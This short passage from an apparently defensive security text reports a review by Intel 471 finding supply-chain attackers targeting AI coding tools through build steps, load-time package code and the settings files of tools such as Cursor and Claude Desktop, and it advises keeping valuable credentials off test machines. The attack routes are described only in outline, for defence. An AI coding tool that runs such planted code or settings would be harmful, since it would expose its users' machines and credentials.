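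Attackers are adapting to the new defaults. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Attackers Are Targeting AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes a review by the security company Intel 471, which found attackers trying to use build steps, code that runs when a program loads a package, and the settings files of tools such as Cursor and Claude Desktop. None of these methods requires an install script. A package that passes every control during installation can still run harmful code when the tests first run, so the machine that runs them should not hold valuable credentials.
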